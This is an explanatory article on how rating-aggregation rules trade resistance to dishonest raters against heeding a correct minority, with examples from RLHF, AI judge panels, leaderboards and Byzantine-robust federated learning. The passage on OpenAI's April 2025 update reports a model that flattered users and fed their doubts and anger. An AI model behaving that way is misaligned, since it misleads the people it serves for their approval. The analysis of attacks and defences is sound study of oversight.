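# How feedback systems can resist manipulation without ignoring correct minorities

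## Combining many ratings into one judgement

A feedback system collects judgements from many people or AI models and combines them into a single result. Online shops turn customer reviews into star ratings this way, and AI companies use similar methods to train their models and decide which ones to release.

Feedback systems have to guard against raters who lie. A seller may buy good reviews, or a rival may post bad ones. The usual protection is to limit how far any small group of raters can move the result. But this also limits the influence of a small group that is right before everyone else, as sometimes happens.

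A *rater* here is any person or AI model whose judgement of an item goes into a combined result. An *aggregation rule* is the procedure that turns the separate ratings into one score, label or decision. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, write it as a function J = F(J₁, …, Jₙ), which takes the individual judgements J₁, …, Jₙ and returns one collective judgement J. The rule need not be explicit. Their definition also covers a herd of animals settling on a direction of travel, and by the same logic it covers a manager who listens to everyone and then decides.

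Combining judgements can work very well. Dietrich and List describe an experiment that the statistician Francis Galton reported in 1907, in which around 800 visitors to an English agricultural fair guessed the weight of an ox. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds, 0.75% above the ox's actual weight of 1,198 pounds, while the average visitor was much further off.

### Four common rules

The *mean*, or ordinary average, is the sum of the scores divided by the number of raters. *Majority vote* picks the option that more than half of the raters support. The *median* is the middle score when the scores are listed from lowest to highest. A *trimmed mean* drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest.

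Suppose eleven raters score an AI answer that tells a parent how much of a painkiller to give a child. The scale runs from 0 (dangerous) to 10 (safe). Nine raters give the answer 8 and two give it 1. The mean is (9 × 8 + 2 × 1) / 11, or about 6.7, and the median is 8. If the company accepts only answers that score at least 7, this one passes if the company uses the median but fails if it uses the mean.

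The eleven scores would be the same whether the two low ones came from attackers who want the company's model to look bad or from pharmacists who noticed that the dose is ten times too high. The other nine raters lacked the training to see that error.

The table shows the result under each rule and how many of the eleven raters would have to give 1, with the others giving 8, before the answer failed. For the majority vote, a score of 7 or more counts as a vote for "safe".

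| Rule | Result with nine 8s and two 1s | Low scores needed for the answer to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.7 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one score at each end | 7.2 | 3 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping two scores at each end | 8 | 4 |
| Median | 8 | 6 |
| Majority vote | "safe", by nine to two | 6 |

The differences come from *influence*, the amount by which one rater's report can change the result. Under the mean, a rater who changes a score by one point moves the result by 1/11 of a point, whatever the other ten gave, so a switch from one end of the scale to the other moves it by 10/11. Under the median, one of the nine could switch from 8 to 0 and the result would stay at 8. The median depends on the order of the scores, so how far a low score lies below the others makes no difference.

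The US standards agency NIST illustrates this in its statistics handbook with 10,000 random numbers from a distribution that centres on zero but occasionally produces enormous values. Their mean was 3.70, well above the vast majority of the numbers, while their median was −0.016.

Ratings on a fixed scale cannot be that extreme, but a few top scores can still shift a mean considerably. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a decentralised system in which AI agents carry public reputation scores. The typical agent needed one more maximum rating to raise its mean score to 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the blockchain, needed five or fewer. The number needed grows in proportion to the ratings an agent already has, so popular agents' scores are harder to raise. To fully control a median, an attacker would have to corrupt about half of the ratings.

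The mean also gives honest raters a reason to exaggerate. Suppose ten raters give 8 and the eleventh thinks the right score is 6. If the eleventh rater reports 6, the mean is 7.8. Reporting 0 lowers it to 7.3, which is closer to what that rater believes. The median is 8 either way, so exaggerating gains nothing. This is part of why Dietrich and List conclude that the median, though imperfect, does better overall than averaging. The median also works on labels such as "unsafe", "borderline" and "safe", which have an order but no meaningful average.

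If the raters are honest and their errors follow a bell curve, the mean is the best estimate available, as NIST notes, and switching to the median loses precision. The median also resembles a majority vote. With an odd number of raters, it is the only value that a majority considers not too high and a majority considers not too low. Two pharmacists among eleven raters are too few to form either majority, even if they are right.

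A trimmed mean is a compromise used in figure skating. The sport's governing body, the International Skating Union, typically drops the highest and lowest scores for each element of a performance and averages the rest, as it explained in Reuters' *Olympics-Figure skating-ISU stands by ice dance scoring amid Olympic fan backlash* (2026) after a dispute at the Milan Cortina Winter Games. A French judge had scored a French couple nearly eight points above the American world champions in the free dance, and the French won gold by 225.82 points to 224.39. AP reported that the Americans would have won without that judge's scores.

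So the trimming limited one judge's influence but still left enough to decide a medal. This is partly because when an extreme score is dropped, a milder score that would otherwise have been dropped now counts. We can't tell from the marks alone whether the judge was biased or sincerely preferred the French performance. The union stood by the result.

### Manipulation resistance and responsiveness

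*Manipulation resistance* is how little a group of dishonest raters of a given size can change the result. The definition has to include the group's size because two attackers out of eleven raters cannot move the median in the example at all, while six can put it wherever they like.

Researchers have defined resistance to manipulation in different ways. Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, study systems that recommend films or books. They call a system (n, c)-robust if an attacker with at most n fake identities can add no more than c to the total error in its recommendations across all items. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, measure the squared difference between the score an item receives under attack and the score it would have received from honest raters alone.

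By either measure, a system can easily achieve perfect resistance by ignoring its raters, but users then learn nothing from it. Resnick and Sami point out that a recommender could discard every rating and make arbitrary recommendations. Goyal and colleagues make the same point about a system that gives every item the same score.

*Responsiveness* is how few informed raters, and how little time, it takes for a correct view to change the result. It matters most for a *correct minority*, meaning raters who disagree with most others and are right about a question that has a right answer, such as the dose in the example. If the two low scores come from pharmacists, the mean is responsive enough to stop the answer, but the median would stop it only if four of the other nine raters changed their minds.

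Delay is a separate problem, because people may keep reading the answer while ratings come in. Suppose the nine keep their scores and each week one more pharmacist gives the answer a 1. The median stays at 8 for six weeks. In the seventh week there are as many low scores as high ones, and the median falls to 4.5, halfway between the two middle scores. The verdict is now right, but it came too late for a parent who read the answer in the second week.

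Such delays occur in Community Notes, the programme on the social network X in which contributors write corrections to misleading posts and other contributors rate those corrections. A correction appears only once enough raters of the right kind have supported it, and by then the post has often done most of its spreading. Goyal and colleagues, who study the programme, therefore require a good system's estimates to settle quickly as ratings accumulate. This requirement is weaker than responsiveness, since an estimate can settle quickly on a wrong value, and they also require the estimate to approach the item's true quality.

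### Where AI oversight combines ratings

Much of the control people have over what AI models learn, and over which models are released to the public, depends on rules for combining ratings. The best-known source of these ratings is paid annotators, whose judgements are used to train models.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give the kind of responses that people rated highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers that people have written. Annotators then compare pairs of the model's responses and pick the better one, which is often much easier than writing an ideal answer. Finally, developers adjust the model to produce more of what the annotators preferred, with a penalty for straying too far from the earlier version.

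A reward model replaces the annotators during that last step. Developers often build it from a language model, swapping the output layer for one that gives each response a single number, r. They fit it so that the difference between two responses' numbers predicts which one the annotators choose. The predicted probability that people prefer response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

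If nine of eleven annotators prefer A, the reward gap that best fits their choices is about 1.5. If ten do, it is about 2.3. The reward model therefore reflects dissent, provided that the dissenting votes reach it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent projects first reduce the annotators' choices to a majority vote and treat the rest as noise. A nine-to-two vote then looks the same as a unanimous one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers also filter out items on which annotators disagree a lot, or give them less weight.

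Treating some ratings as noise is partly justified, because people sometimes give answers without holding an opinion. But ratings that agree with the majority can be noise too. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority's verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, professional workforces supply comparisons under contract, but the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is not publicly known. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how developers moved from the single three-step pipeline of 2022 to more complicated recipes that rely heavily on rewards a computer can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Human ratings matter most for tasks where no such check exists.

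Ordinary users also rate answers, often by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that in April 2025 the company used these clicks as an additional reward signal when training an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. Anthropic (2026) lists user feedback among the possible training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026. These raters are numerous and cost almost nothing, but a click shows only whether someone liked an answer, and OpenAI found that users sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

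Public leaderboards combine votes to rank whole models. On Arena, a popular leaderboard, visitors see responses from two unnamed models and vote for one. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site turns these votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that links annotators' choices to rewards in RLHF. The site counts only votes cast before visitors learn the models' names. Visitors may vote as often as they like, which gives the site more data but also makes it a natural target for organised voting.

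In a *judge panel*, several AI models evaluate the same output and a rule combines their verdicts. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) describes a panel for medical answers that is similar to the eleven-rater example. Five language models score each answer from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, such as factual error or loss of privacy. The system takes the median of the five scores for each kind and marks the answer "Critical" if any median reaches 0.4. As the designers intended, one or two unreliable judges cannot force a verdict on their own. For the same reason, if two judges spot a dangerous dose and score it 0.9 while the other three score it 0.1, the median is 0.1 and the answer passes for that kind of harm.

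Expert review before release usually has no formula for combining opinions. At OpenAI, experienced staff try each new model and report how it behaves, while a small number of users try it in a live test. Before the April 2025 update, some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The test users liked it, and the company released it. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. OpenAI withdrew it within days and later called the launch "the wrong call".

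Those testers had noticed a real problem, but on another occasion the uneasy testers might be mistaken. A company that let any two testers block a release would also give that power to anyone who could get two people onto the panel. Can a system resist manipulation and still respond to a correct minority, and what would it have to give up to do so?

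## Why a limit on attackers also limits correct dissenters

If a rule uses only the scores, any cap on how far two attackers can move a result applies equally to two pharmacists who dissent correctly. Working out how much influence the pharmacists lose requires exact measures of how far raters can move a result.

### Influence and breakdown point

A rater's influence is the gap between the highest and lowest results they can produce by choosing any score on the scale while everyone else's scores stay fixed. A group's influence is measured the same way, with its members choosing their scores together.

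Under the mean, m raters out of n on a 0-to-10 scale have an influence of 10m/n, whatever scores the others give. For two raters out of eleven, that is about 1.8 points. Under the median, influence depends on the other scores. If ten of eleven scores are fixed, the eleventh rater can move the median only between the fifth-lowest and sixth-lowest of those ten. If these are 6 and 8, the rater can choose any result from 6 to 8. If both are 8, the rater has no influence. A lone dissenter can therefore change the result when the others disagree around the middle, but not when they all agree.

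A rule's *breakdown point* is the largest share of arbitrary reports it can tolerate before those reports can move its result without limit. The mean's breakdown point is zero, because one rater who can send any number can move the mean anywhere. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) makes the same point about networks of computers, where a single faulty machine can skew a plain average arbitrarily. A trimmed mean that drops k scores at each end tolerates k bad reports, and the median of eleven scores tolerates five. In larger groups, the median's breakdown point approaches one half. No rule that treats all raters alike can do better, since it would have no basis for favoring an honest half over a lying half.

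Ratings on a 0-to-10 scale can't include a score of a million, so the breakdown point makes the mean look worse than it is, and influence is the better guide. A high breakdown point also guarantees little about accuracy. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) points out that classical robust statistics required only that the result stay bounded.

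Resisting manipulation reduces precision somewhat, even when everyone is honest. If honest errors follow a bell curve and the group is large, the median's variance is π/2, or about 1.57, times the mean's. The median's *efficiency* is therefore 2/π, or about 64%, so the median of 100 ratings is about as precise as the mean of 64. Trimmed means fall between the two in precision.

| Rule | Breakdown point with eleven raters | Influence of two raters when the other nine give 8 | Efficiency on bell-curve errors (large groups) |
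|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 1.8 points | 100% |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one score in eleven at each end | 1/11 (9%) | 1.1 points | 95% |
| Trimmed mean, dropping two scores in eleven at each end | 2/11 (18%) | 0 | 89% |
| Median | 5/11 (45%) | 0 | 64% |

Dropping two scores at each end removes all of the two raters' influence and reduces precision by only 11%. But the efficiency figures assume that honest errors scatter evenly around the truth and that no rater knows more than another. When honest reports are skewed, the median differs from the mean, and collecting more reports doesn't close the gap. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi give the example of a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26. The assumption of equal knowledge fails when two pharmacists give a dangerous answer a 1 while other raters score it around 8, because the pharmacists' low scores reflect expertise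 rather than random error.

### Why exaggeration gains nothing under the median

Exaggerating gained nothing under the median in the earlier example, and the formula for the median's influence shows that no single rater ever gains by misreporting. Suppose again that the fifth of the ten fixed scores is 6 and the sixth is 8. A rater who believes the right score is 3 gets a median of 6 by reporting either 3 or 0, and reporting anything above 6 moves the median further from 3. A rater who believes it is 7 can report 7 and get a median of 7. The median is therefore *strategyproof*, meaning that an honest report always does at least as well as any other. Researchers have since tried to build this property into RLHF.

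The property applies to raters who want the result to be close to what they believe. It doesn't stop an attacker who wants a low score and reports one, but the median limits that attacker by giving each rater little influence. The property also means that the pharmacists can't make up for their small number by exaggerating.

When several questions depend on each other, the median is still strategyproof, but its answers can contradict each other. In an example from Dietrich and List, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and total output. Each expert's three figures are consistent, but the medians are not. The median output per worker (106,000 euros) times the median number of workers (26 million) is 2,756 billion euros, while the median estimate of total output is 2,900 billion. A group that wants consistent answers therefore needs a different rule, but Dietrich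 and List prove that with three or more linked questions, no consistent and strategyproof rule also accepts any consistent set of opinions and treats all raters alike and all answers alike.

### The argument

The link between stopping attackers and stopping dissenters rests on three premises:

1. The rule's only input is the reports.
2. Attackers can send any report that experts could send.
3. No group of m raters can move the result by more than a set amount, c.

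It follows that m correct experts cannot move the result by more than c.

The cap alone is enough for this conclusion, because it applies to any group of m raters, including m experts. The other two premises rule out a cap that applies only to attackers. In the painkiller example, the eleven scores are the same whether the two 1s come from attackers or from pharmacists, so a rule that returns 8 to frustrate the attackers also returns 8 when the low scores come from pharmacists. Randomizing the rule doesn't help, because the odds of each result would be the same in both cases.

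In the example, the other nine raters give 8 and the answer fails below 7, so the dissenters have to lower the result by more than one point. If c is less than one point, two raters can't block an answer, whether they are attackers targeting a good one or pharmacists who have spotted a dangerous one. If the rule lets any two raters lower the result that far, the pharmacists can block the dangerous answer, but attackers can also block a good one.

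The cap applies only to groups up to a certain size. A trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest scores ignores two dissenters, but four can make the answer fail. A correct minority can therefore affect the result if it is sufficiently larger than the group of attackers the designer planned for.

The cap can also be small without being zero. *Clipping* sets a maximum distance from a reference score and moves any score beyond that distance back to the maximum. With a reference of 8 and a maximum distance of 1, each pharmacist's 1 counts as a 7, and the average of all eleven scores is 7.8. The answer still passes, but the dissent now lowers its score, and a company could have someone review any answer whose score dips. Attackers could cause such dips too, but they would waste a reviewer's time instead of deciding the outcome.

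The premise that reports are the only input is often false, and where it is true, a designer can add other inputs. A platform can check who holds a pharmacy licence. It can give more weight to raters who were right before, which is called track-record weighting. It can ask raters for evidence, such as the dosing table that the answer contradicts. Any of these lets a rule treat identical scores differently. The system is then only as secure as the check, because attackers will forge licences if they are easy to forge.

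Attackers can send any report an expert can send only if faking an honest report is as easy as giving one. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* finds that participants who break every rule of a training process do more damage to the trained model's performance on new data than participants who supply bad data but otherwise follow the rules. Forcing attackers to follow the rules therefore helps, but it helps little with bare ratings, because anyone can enter a 1 without breaking the rules.

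### The same problem among computers

The most precise work on this trade-off comes from *federated learning*, in which many devices or institutions train one shared model without handing over their data. Each participant, or worker, uses its own data to compute an update to the model and sends the update to a central server, which combines the updates and sends back the new model. A worker that may send anything, through malice or malfunction, is called *Byzantine*. The term comes from a 1982 paper about generals who must agree on a plan even though some may be traitors. In a feedback system, the raters correspond to workers and their reports correspond to updates.

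Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, consider a worker whose update looks nothing like the others. The server should ignore the worker if it is malicious, but the update is especially valuable if the worker holds unusual data, such as a hospital's records of a rare disease. They conclude that "it is impossible for the server to distinguish between the two situations".

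They proved that for any training method, there are cases in which the final error is at least proportional to δ × ζ², where δ is the share of Byzantine workers and ζ² is the average squared difference between one honest worker's update and the average honest update. Doubling either δ or ζ² doubles this lower bound, and longer training doesn't reduce it. The bound is zero if there are no attackers. It is also zero if all honest workers agree, because anyone who differs must then be an attacker.

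A later proof in *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows why by describing two situations that produce identical reports but have different right answers. The same reasoning applies to the eleven ratings. Suppose exactly two raters are known to be dishonest, and the server must estimate the average of the nine honest scores. In one situation, the two raters who gave 1 are lying, and the honest average is 8. In the other, two of the raters who gave 8 are lying, perhaps because they work for the company that sells the model, so the honest scores are two 1s and seven 8s, which average about 6.4. The server receives the same numbers either way, so any estimate it gives will be off by at least about 0.78 in one of the two situations.

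### What it costs when nobody attacks

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi also measured the loss in an experiment without attackers. They used 20 honest workers to train a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits from the standard MNIST images. Some digits were much more common in the data than others, and different workers held different digits. A worker with rare digits was like a correct minority because its updates differed from most others and contained information the model needed.

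They compared plain averaging with four more resistant rules. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the median of each number in the updates separately. The *geometric median* picks the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. *Krum* picks the single update closest to its neighbours. *Centred clipping*, like the clipping described above, shortens updates that lie too far from a reference point and then averages all the updates.

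In a separate experiment, 5 of 25 workers were attackers, and all 5 copied the update of one honest worker. The digits were equally common this time, but each honest worker again held only some of them. This "mimic" attack is the clearest example of the premise about attackers' reports, because no filter can tell a copy from the original.

The table shows how often the trained models recognised digits correctly. It also includes results with *bucketing*, a remedy in which the server randomly pairs the workers, averages each pair and then applies the rule to those averages.

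| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, with bucketing | 20% attackers | 20% attackers, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 98.75% | 98.74% | 92.73% | 92.67% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.36% | 95.59% | 64.27% | 78.60% |
| Geometric median | 82.60% | 97.34% | 78.93% | 91.17% |
| Krum | 89.90% | 93.27% | 37.33% | 53.15% |
| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 98.75% | 91.53% | 92.56% |

Without any attackers, the coordinate-wise median scored more than 18 percentage points below plain averaging. It scored 97.72% when all workers held similar data, so the loss came almost entirely from the differences between honest workers. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, the models that scored below 90% had learned only the two or three most common digits. The median had treated the workers with rare digits as outliers.

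Bucketing, which here means averaging updates in pairs, recovered much of the loss because the averages differ less from each other than individual updates do. However, one attacker corrupts the average of its pair, so the share of bad inputs can double.

With no attackers, centred clipping did as well as averaging, and under the mimic attack it did nearly as well. This shows that a system can limit each participant's influence without silencing unusual participants, and that the median loses far more accuracy than it needs to. But the mimic attack is a poor test of whether clipping protects against attackers, because copying an honest worker only gives that worker extra weight, and plain averaging withstood the attack best. The same paper provides better evidence from four other attacks, including one in which attackers reverse the direction of their updates. Across these experiments, clipping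 came close to the accuracy the researchers would expect without attackers.

Clipping had an easier task than a rating system does. The maximum length was generous, so clipping may have left most honest updates unchanged, which would explain why it was almost as accurate as averaging. A limit this loose stops attackers who send enormous updates, but a rating scale from 0 to 10 already rules out enormous ratings. The mean of eleven ratings is in effect a clipped average, and two raters can still move it by 1.8 points.

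One model can also learn both the common and the rare digits. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the error floor disappears when a single model can satisfy every honest worker, because the honest updates converge as training goes on and the attackers' updates stand out. But when one honest rater gives an answer an 8 and another gives it a 1, no single score can satisfy both.

The limit is also hard to choose because the right value depends on how much honest workers differ, which the server doesn't know. The proven guarantee for clipping holds only when at most 10% of workers are attackers. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) report in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* that a fixed limit helps against some attacks but has no effect or even does harm against others, so they propose limits that adapt during training.

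### What newer work adds

These experiments are several years old and used a small network on an easy task. Researchers have since confirmed the basic trade-off and measured it more precisely.

Allouah and colleagues found that disagreement among honest workers lowers the share of attackers any method can survive. The limit of one half assumes that honest differences stay within a fixed bound. Their analysis also allows these differences to grow with the distance from the best model, at a rate B, which happens even in simple tasks such as fitting a straight line to data. The breakdown point then falls from one half to 1/(2 + B²), which is one third when B = 1 and one sixth when B = 2.

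Training for longer doesn't solve the problem either. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) splits the final error into a part that shrinks as training continues and a part that doesn't. It proves lower bounds for both parts and gives methods that nearly reach them, so a better method of the same type could improve on these only slightly.

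Yang, Shi and Li (2025) prove in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* that a rule's worst-case error without attackers grows with the number of attackers it can tolerate. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) extend this result in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* to cases with some attackers, but fewer than the designer planned for.

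Their definition of a robust rule applies to the painkiller example. If a rule guards against k bad reports, it must meet a condition for every choice of k reports to set aside. The squared distance between the rule's result and the mean of the remaining reports must be at most κ times the variance of those remaining reports, where κ is a fixed number. With k = 2, we can set aside the two 1s. The remaining nine scores are all 8, so their variance is zero and the rule must return exactly 8. This holds for every rule that meets the definition, no matter who gave the two low scores.

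Chen and colleagues then show that κ is at least k / (n − f − k), where n is the number of reports, f is the number that are actually bad, and k is the number of attackers the rule guards against. For eleven honest raters and a rule that guards against two attackers, this minimum is 2/9. The pharmacists' case reaches it exactly. The mean of all eleven honest scores is 6.73 and the rule returns 8, so the squared error is 1.62, which is 2/9 of the variance of 7.29. If the designer guards against five attackers instead, the minimum rises to 5/6, nearly four times as much.

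Planning for too few attackers is worse than planning for too many, at least where reports have no upper limit, because attackers can then make the error as large as they like. Designers therefore have a reason to plan for too many, which harms honest dissenters. How much of that harm is unavoidable is less certain. The best rule that Chen and colleagues construct has a guarantee 84 times weaker than the theoretical minimum, so the minimum shows how the harm grows but not its exact size.

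A server that keeps a record of each worker's past updates can do better, but only up to a point. In a 2021 paper, Karimireddy and colleagues studied attackers who add a small push in the same direction every round. Each push is too small to notice among the random variation in honest updates, but the pushes add up over many rounds. They proved that any rule that doesn't track which worker sent which update will have a permanent error. They propose using a running average of each worker's updates, which cancels out random variation and makes a steady push visible.

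The remedy works only if the attackers keep the same identities. If different workers can turn malicious in each round, no method avoids the error. On a rating site, an attacker could get the same effect by opening new accounts. *Sybil accounts*, which one person or group controls and presents as independent raters, are therefore a problem for any defence that relies on history. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance.

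Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) prove in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* that running averages of past updates remove the error caused by random variation but not the error caused by lasting differences between honest workers. In their experiments with 17 workers and no attackers, running averages brought the robust rules close to plain averaging when the workers held similar data and their updates were noisy, but a gap remained when the workers held very different data. The same gap appeared in a harder task with colour photographs.

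A pharmacist among untrained raters will disagree with them about doses every time. An attacker who always marks down a rival's answers will also disagree with the other raters persistently. Telling the two apart requires a record of who turned out to be right, not just of who disagreed with whom.

### When the goal is the truth

The bounds from federated learning compare a result with the average of the honest workers. That makes sense when every worker's data should count, but it understates the loss for the painkiller answer. If nine honest raters are wrong and two are right, the honest average is 6.7, while the right score is close to 0.

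Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, measure error against the truth instead. In their model, a question has two possible answers, such as "safe" and "unsafe". Each expert receives a clue that points to one answer and is right with a certain probability. Honest experts report their clue. The k adversaries know the true answer and everyone else's report, and they can coordinate. The rule's only input is the number of experts who chose each answer, and its output is a probability. Guo and Kong look for the rule with the smallest worst-case *regret*, which is how much worse the rule does than someone who knows which experts are honest and how their clues are related.

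If the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the truth, the best rule is a trimmed mean that drops k reports at each end. With eleven experts and k = 2, the rule gives a probability of 0 for "unsafe" when two or fewer experts report it, and 1/7, or 14%, when three do. Ignoring two dissenters completely is therefore the best possible policy in this setting.

Suppose both answers are equally likely at the start and each honest expert is right 80% of the time. The formula gives a worst-case regret of 0.20 with no adversaries and about 0.26 when two of eleven experts are adversaries. If more than 37.5% of the experts are adversaries, the best rule ignores every expert and always gives the same answer.

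If the penalty is instead the squared distance, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily, the best rule with the same numbers puts the probability of "unsafe" at about 26% when two or fewer experts say so. Two dissenters don't add to that doubt, since the figure would be the same if no expert had said so. To calculate it, the designer also has to know how accurate the experts are and how likely each answer was to begin with. Without that knowledge, the best rule under this penalty is to say 50% every time.

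Guo and Kong's rules are optimal for the worst case, but other rules can do better in ordinary cases. They tested their rules on 100 image classifiers that had to decide whether a picture showed, for example, a cat. When a few added adversaries answered at random, plain averaging beat the rule designed for squared error, which was too cautious. When the adversaries always opposed the majority, a version of the trimmed mean and a simple majority vote both reached about 96% accuracy. The trimmed mean also needs a good estimate of k, because its regret grows roughly in proportion to the error in that estimate. Guo and Kong found that even a small group of adversaries can do serious damage when reports are richer and groups of experts are less orderly.

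For a correct minority, the most important assumption is that all honest experts are equally accurate. In this model, a dissenter has received a misleading clue, is lying, or is disagreeing with a majority that was misled. But the two pharmacists know more than the nine untrained raters, so Guo and Kong's result gives no reason to ignore them if the system can identify them.

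## When a minority is right and when to heed it

Calling the two pharmacists a correct minority assumes that the question has a right answer and that the raters' job is to find it, which isn't true of every rating. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may *extend* the designers' judgement, answering as the designers would if they had time to look at every case. They may give *evidence* about something the designers don't know. Or they may have *authority* to decide a matter because they represent the public.

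Whether a dissenting annotator is right depends on the annotators' role. When annotators stand in for the designers, a dissenter is right if the designers would agree with them, and the designers can settle any dispute by looking at the case themselves. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model built with RLHF, this way. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away annotator applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

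When annotators give evidence, who is right depends on the facts, so a single rater can be right even when all the other raters and the designers disagree. One of Coyne's examples is whether a model is correct about the dose of a medicine.

When annotators have the authority to decide how a model should behave, those who are outvoted haven't made a mistake. Coyne's example is whether a model should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a fact, but whether the model should answer is for the public to decide. Outvoted raters can still ask whether the vote was fair, for instance whether the same people lose every time.

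### Factual and value minorities

A *factual minority* knows something that the other raters don't, while a *value minority* may agree with them on every fact and still apply a different standard. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports a likely example of a value minority in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. In the test set, the crowdworkers disagreed about 950 posts. For 405 of these (42.6%), nobody chose "normal" and they disagreed only about whether the post was hate speech or offensive.

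The crowdworkers had also marked the words that justified their labels, which gave the researchers a way to check for careless reading. Of the pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, 73.1% had marked substantially overlapping words, and some had marked exactly the same ones. These pairs seem to have noticed the same thing and judged its severity differently. The evidence is only suggestive, because with three people per post, a two-to-one split could still mean that one of them misread it.

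An expert won't settle this kind of dispute. For questions about a community's standards, Coyne recommends training on the share of annotators who chose each label, since the goal is to measure the spread of opinion. Muhumuza and colleagues would also change how labels are collected, replacing the hate/offensive choice with a graded scale and recruiting annotators from the communities that the posts target.

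Many rating questions mix facts and values. A rater who scores the painkiller answer from 0 to 10 is judging both whether the dose is right and how much risk is acceptable. Coyne suggests asking about the two separately. A company could then check the pharmacists' objection against a dosing table, though the table wouldn't help resolve a dispute about acceptable risk.

### When the majority is probably right

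For questions of fact, the classic argument for trusting the majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement. A group votes between two answers, one of which is correct whatever the group decides. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- **Independence:** whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is.
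- **Competence:** every voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than 1/2.

The probability that the majority is right then rises toward 1 as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties). If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of eleven is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

The size of the majority matters as well. Suppose eleven voters, each independently right 60% of the time, split nine to two on a question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand. The odds that the nine are right are (0.6/0.4)⁷, or about 17 to 1, where 7 is the margin of votes. Without other information about the voters, a system should strongly favor the majority's answer.

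But if p is below 1/2, a bigger group is less likely to reach the right answer by majority vote. Suppose each untrained rater has only a 40% chance of spotting a tenfold dosing error, because the answer is fluent and the number looks plausible. A majority of eleven raters is then right about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even people who are usually right can be mostly wrong on questions where the evidence misleads them.

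### How much weight an expert deserves

Condorcet assumed that all voters are equally skilled. Nitzan and Paroush (1982) worked out the best rule for voters of unequal skill, and *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) explains why it works. The rule assumes that raters err independently, that their accuracies are known, and that "safe" and "unsafe" are equally likely to begin with.

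If an answer is unsafe, a rater with accuracy p says so with probability p. If it is safe, the same rater wrongly calls it unsafe with probability 1 − p. A report of "unsafe" therefore multiplies the odds that the answer is unsafe by p/(1 − p), and a report of "safe" divides them by the same number. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each rater casts a vote with weight

w = log(p/(1 − p)).

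The side with the larger total weight is more likely to be right, and no other rule makes fewer errors on average than choosing that side. A rater who is right half the time has a weight of zero. One who is right less often has a negative weight, because their vote is evidence for the other side.

With natural logarithms, an expert who is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, and a rater who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. Seven such raters have a combined weight of 2.84, so it takes eight to outvote the expert.

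If the two pharmacists are each 95% accurate and the other nine raters are each 60% accurate, the pharmacists' combined weight is 5.89 and the others' is 3.65. The odds are then about 9 to 1 that the pharmacists are right. When all eleven raters were equally skilled, the same split gave odds of 17 to 1 against the two.

A designer may cap the weights because an attacker who takes over the expert's account also gains its weight. Without a cap, that account can outvote seven ordinary raters. Capping every weight at 1.0 reduces that number to two, but it also lets three ordinary raters outvote a genuine expert. When exactly three oppose the expert, the expert is right about 85% of the time but always loses the vote under the cap.

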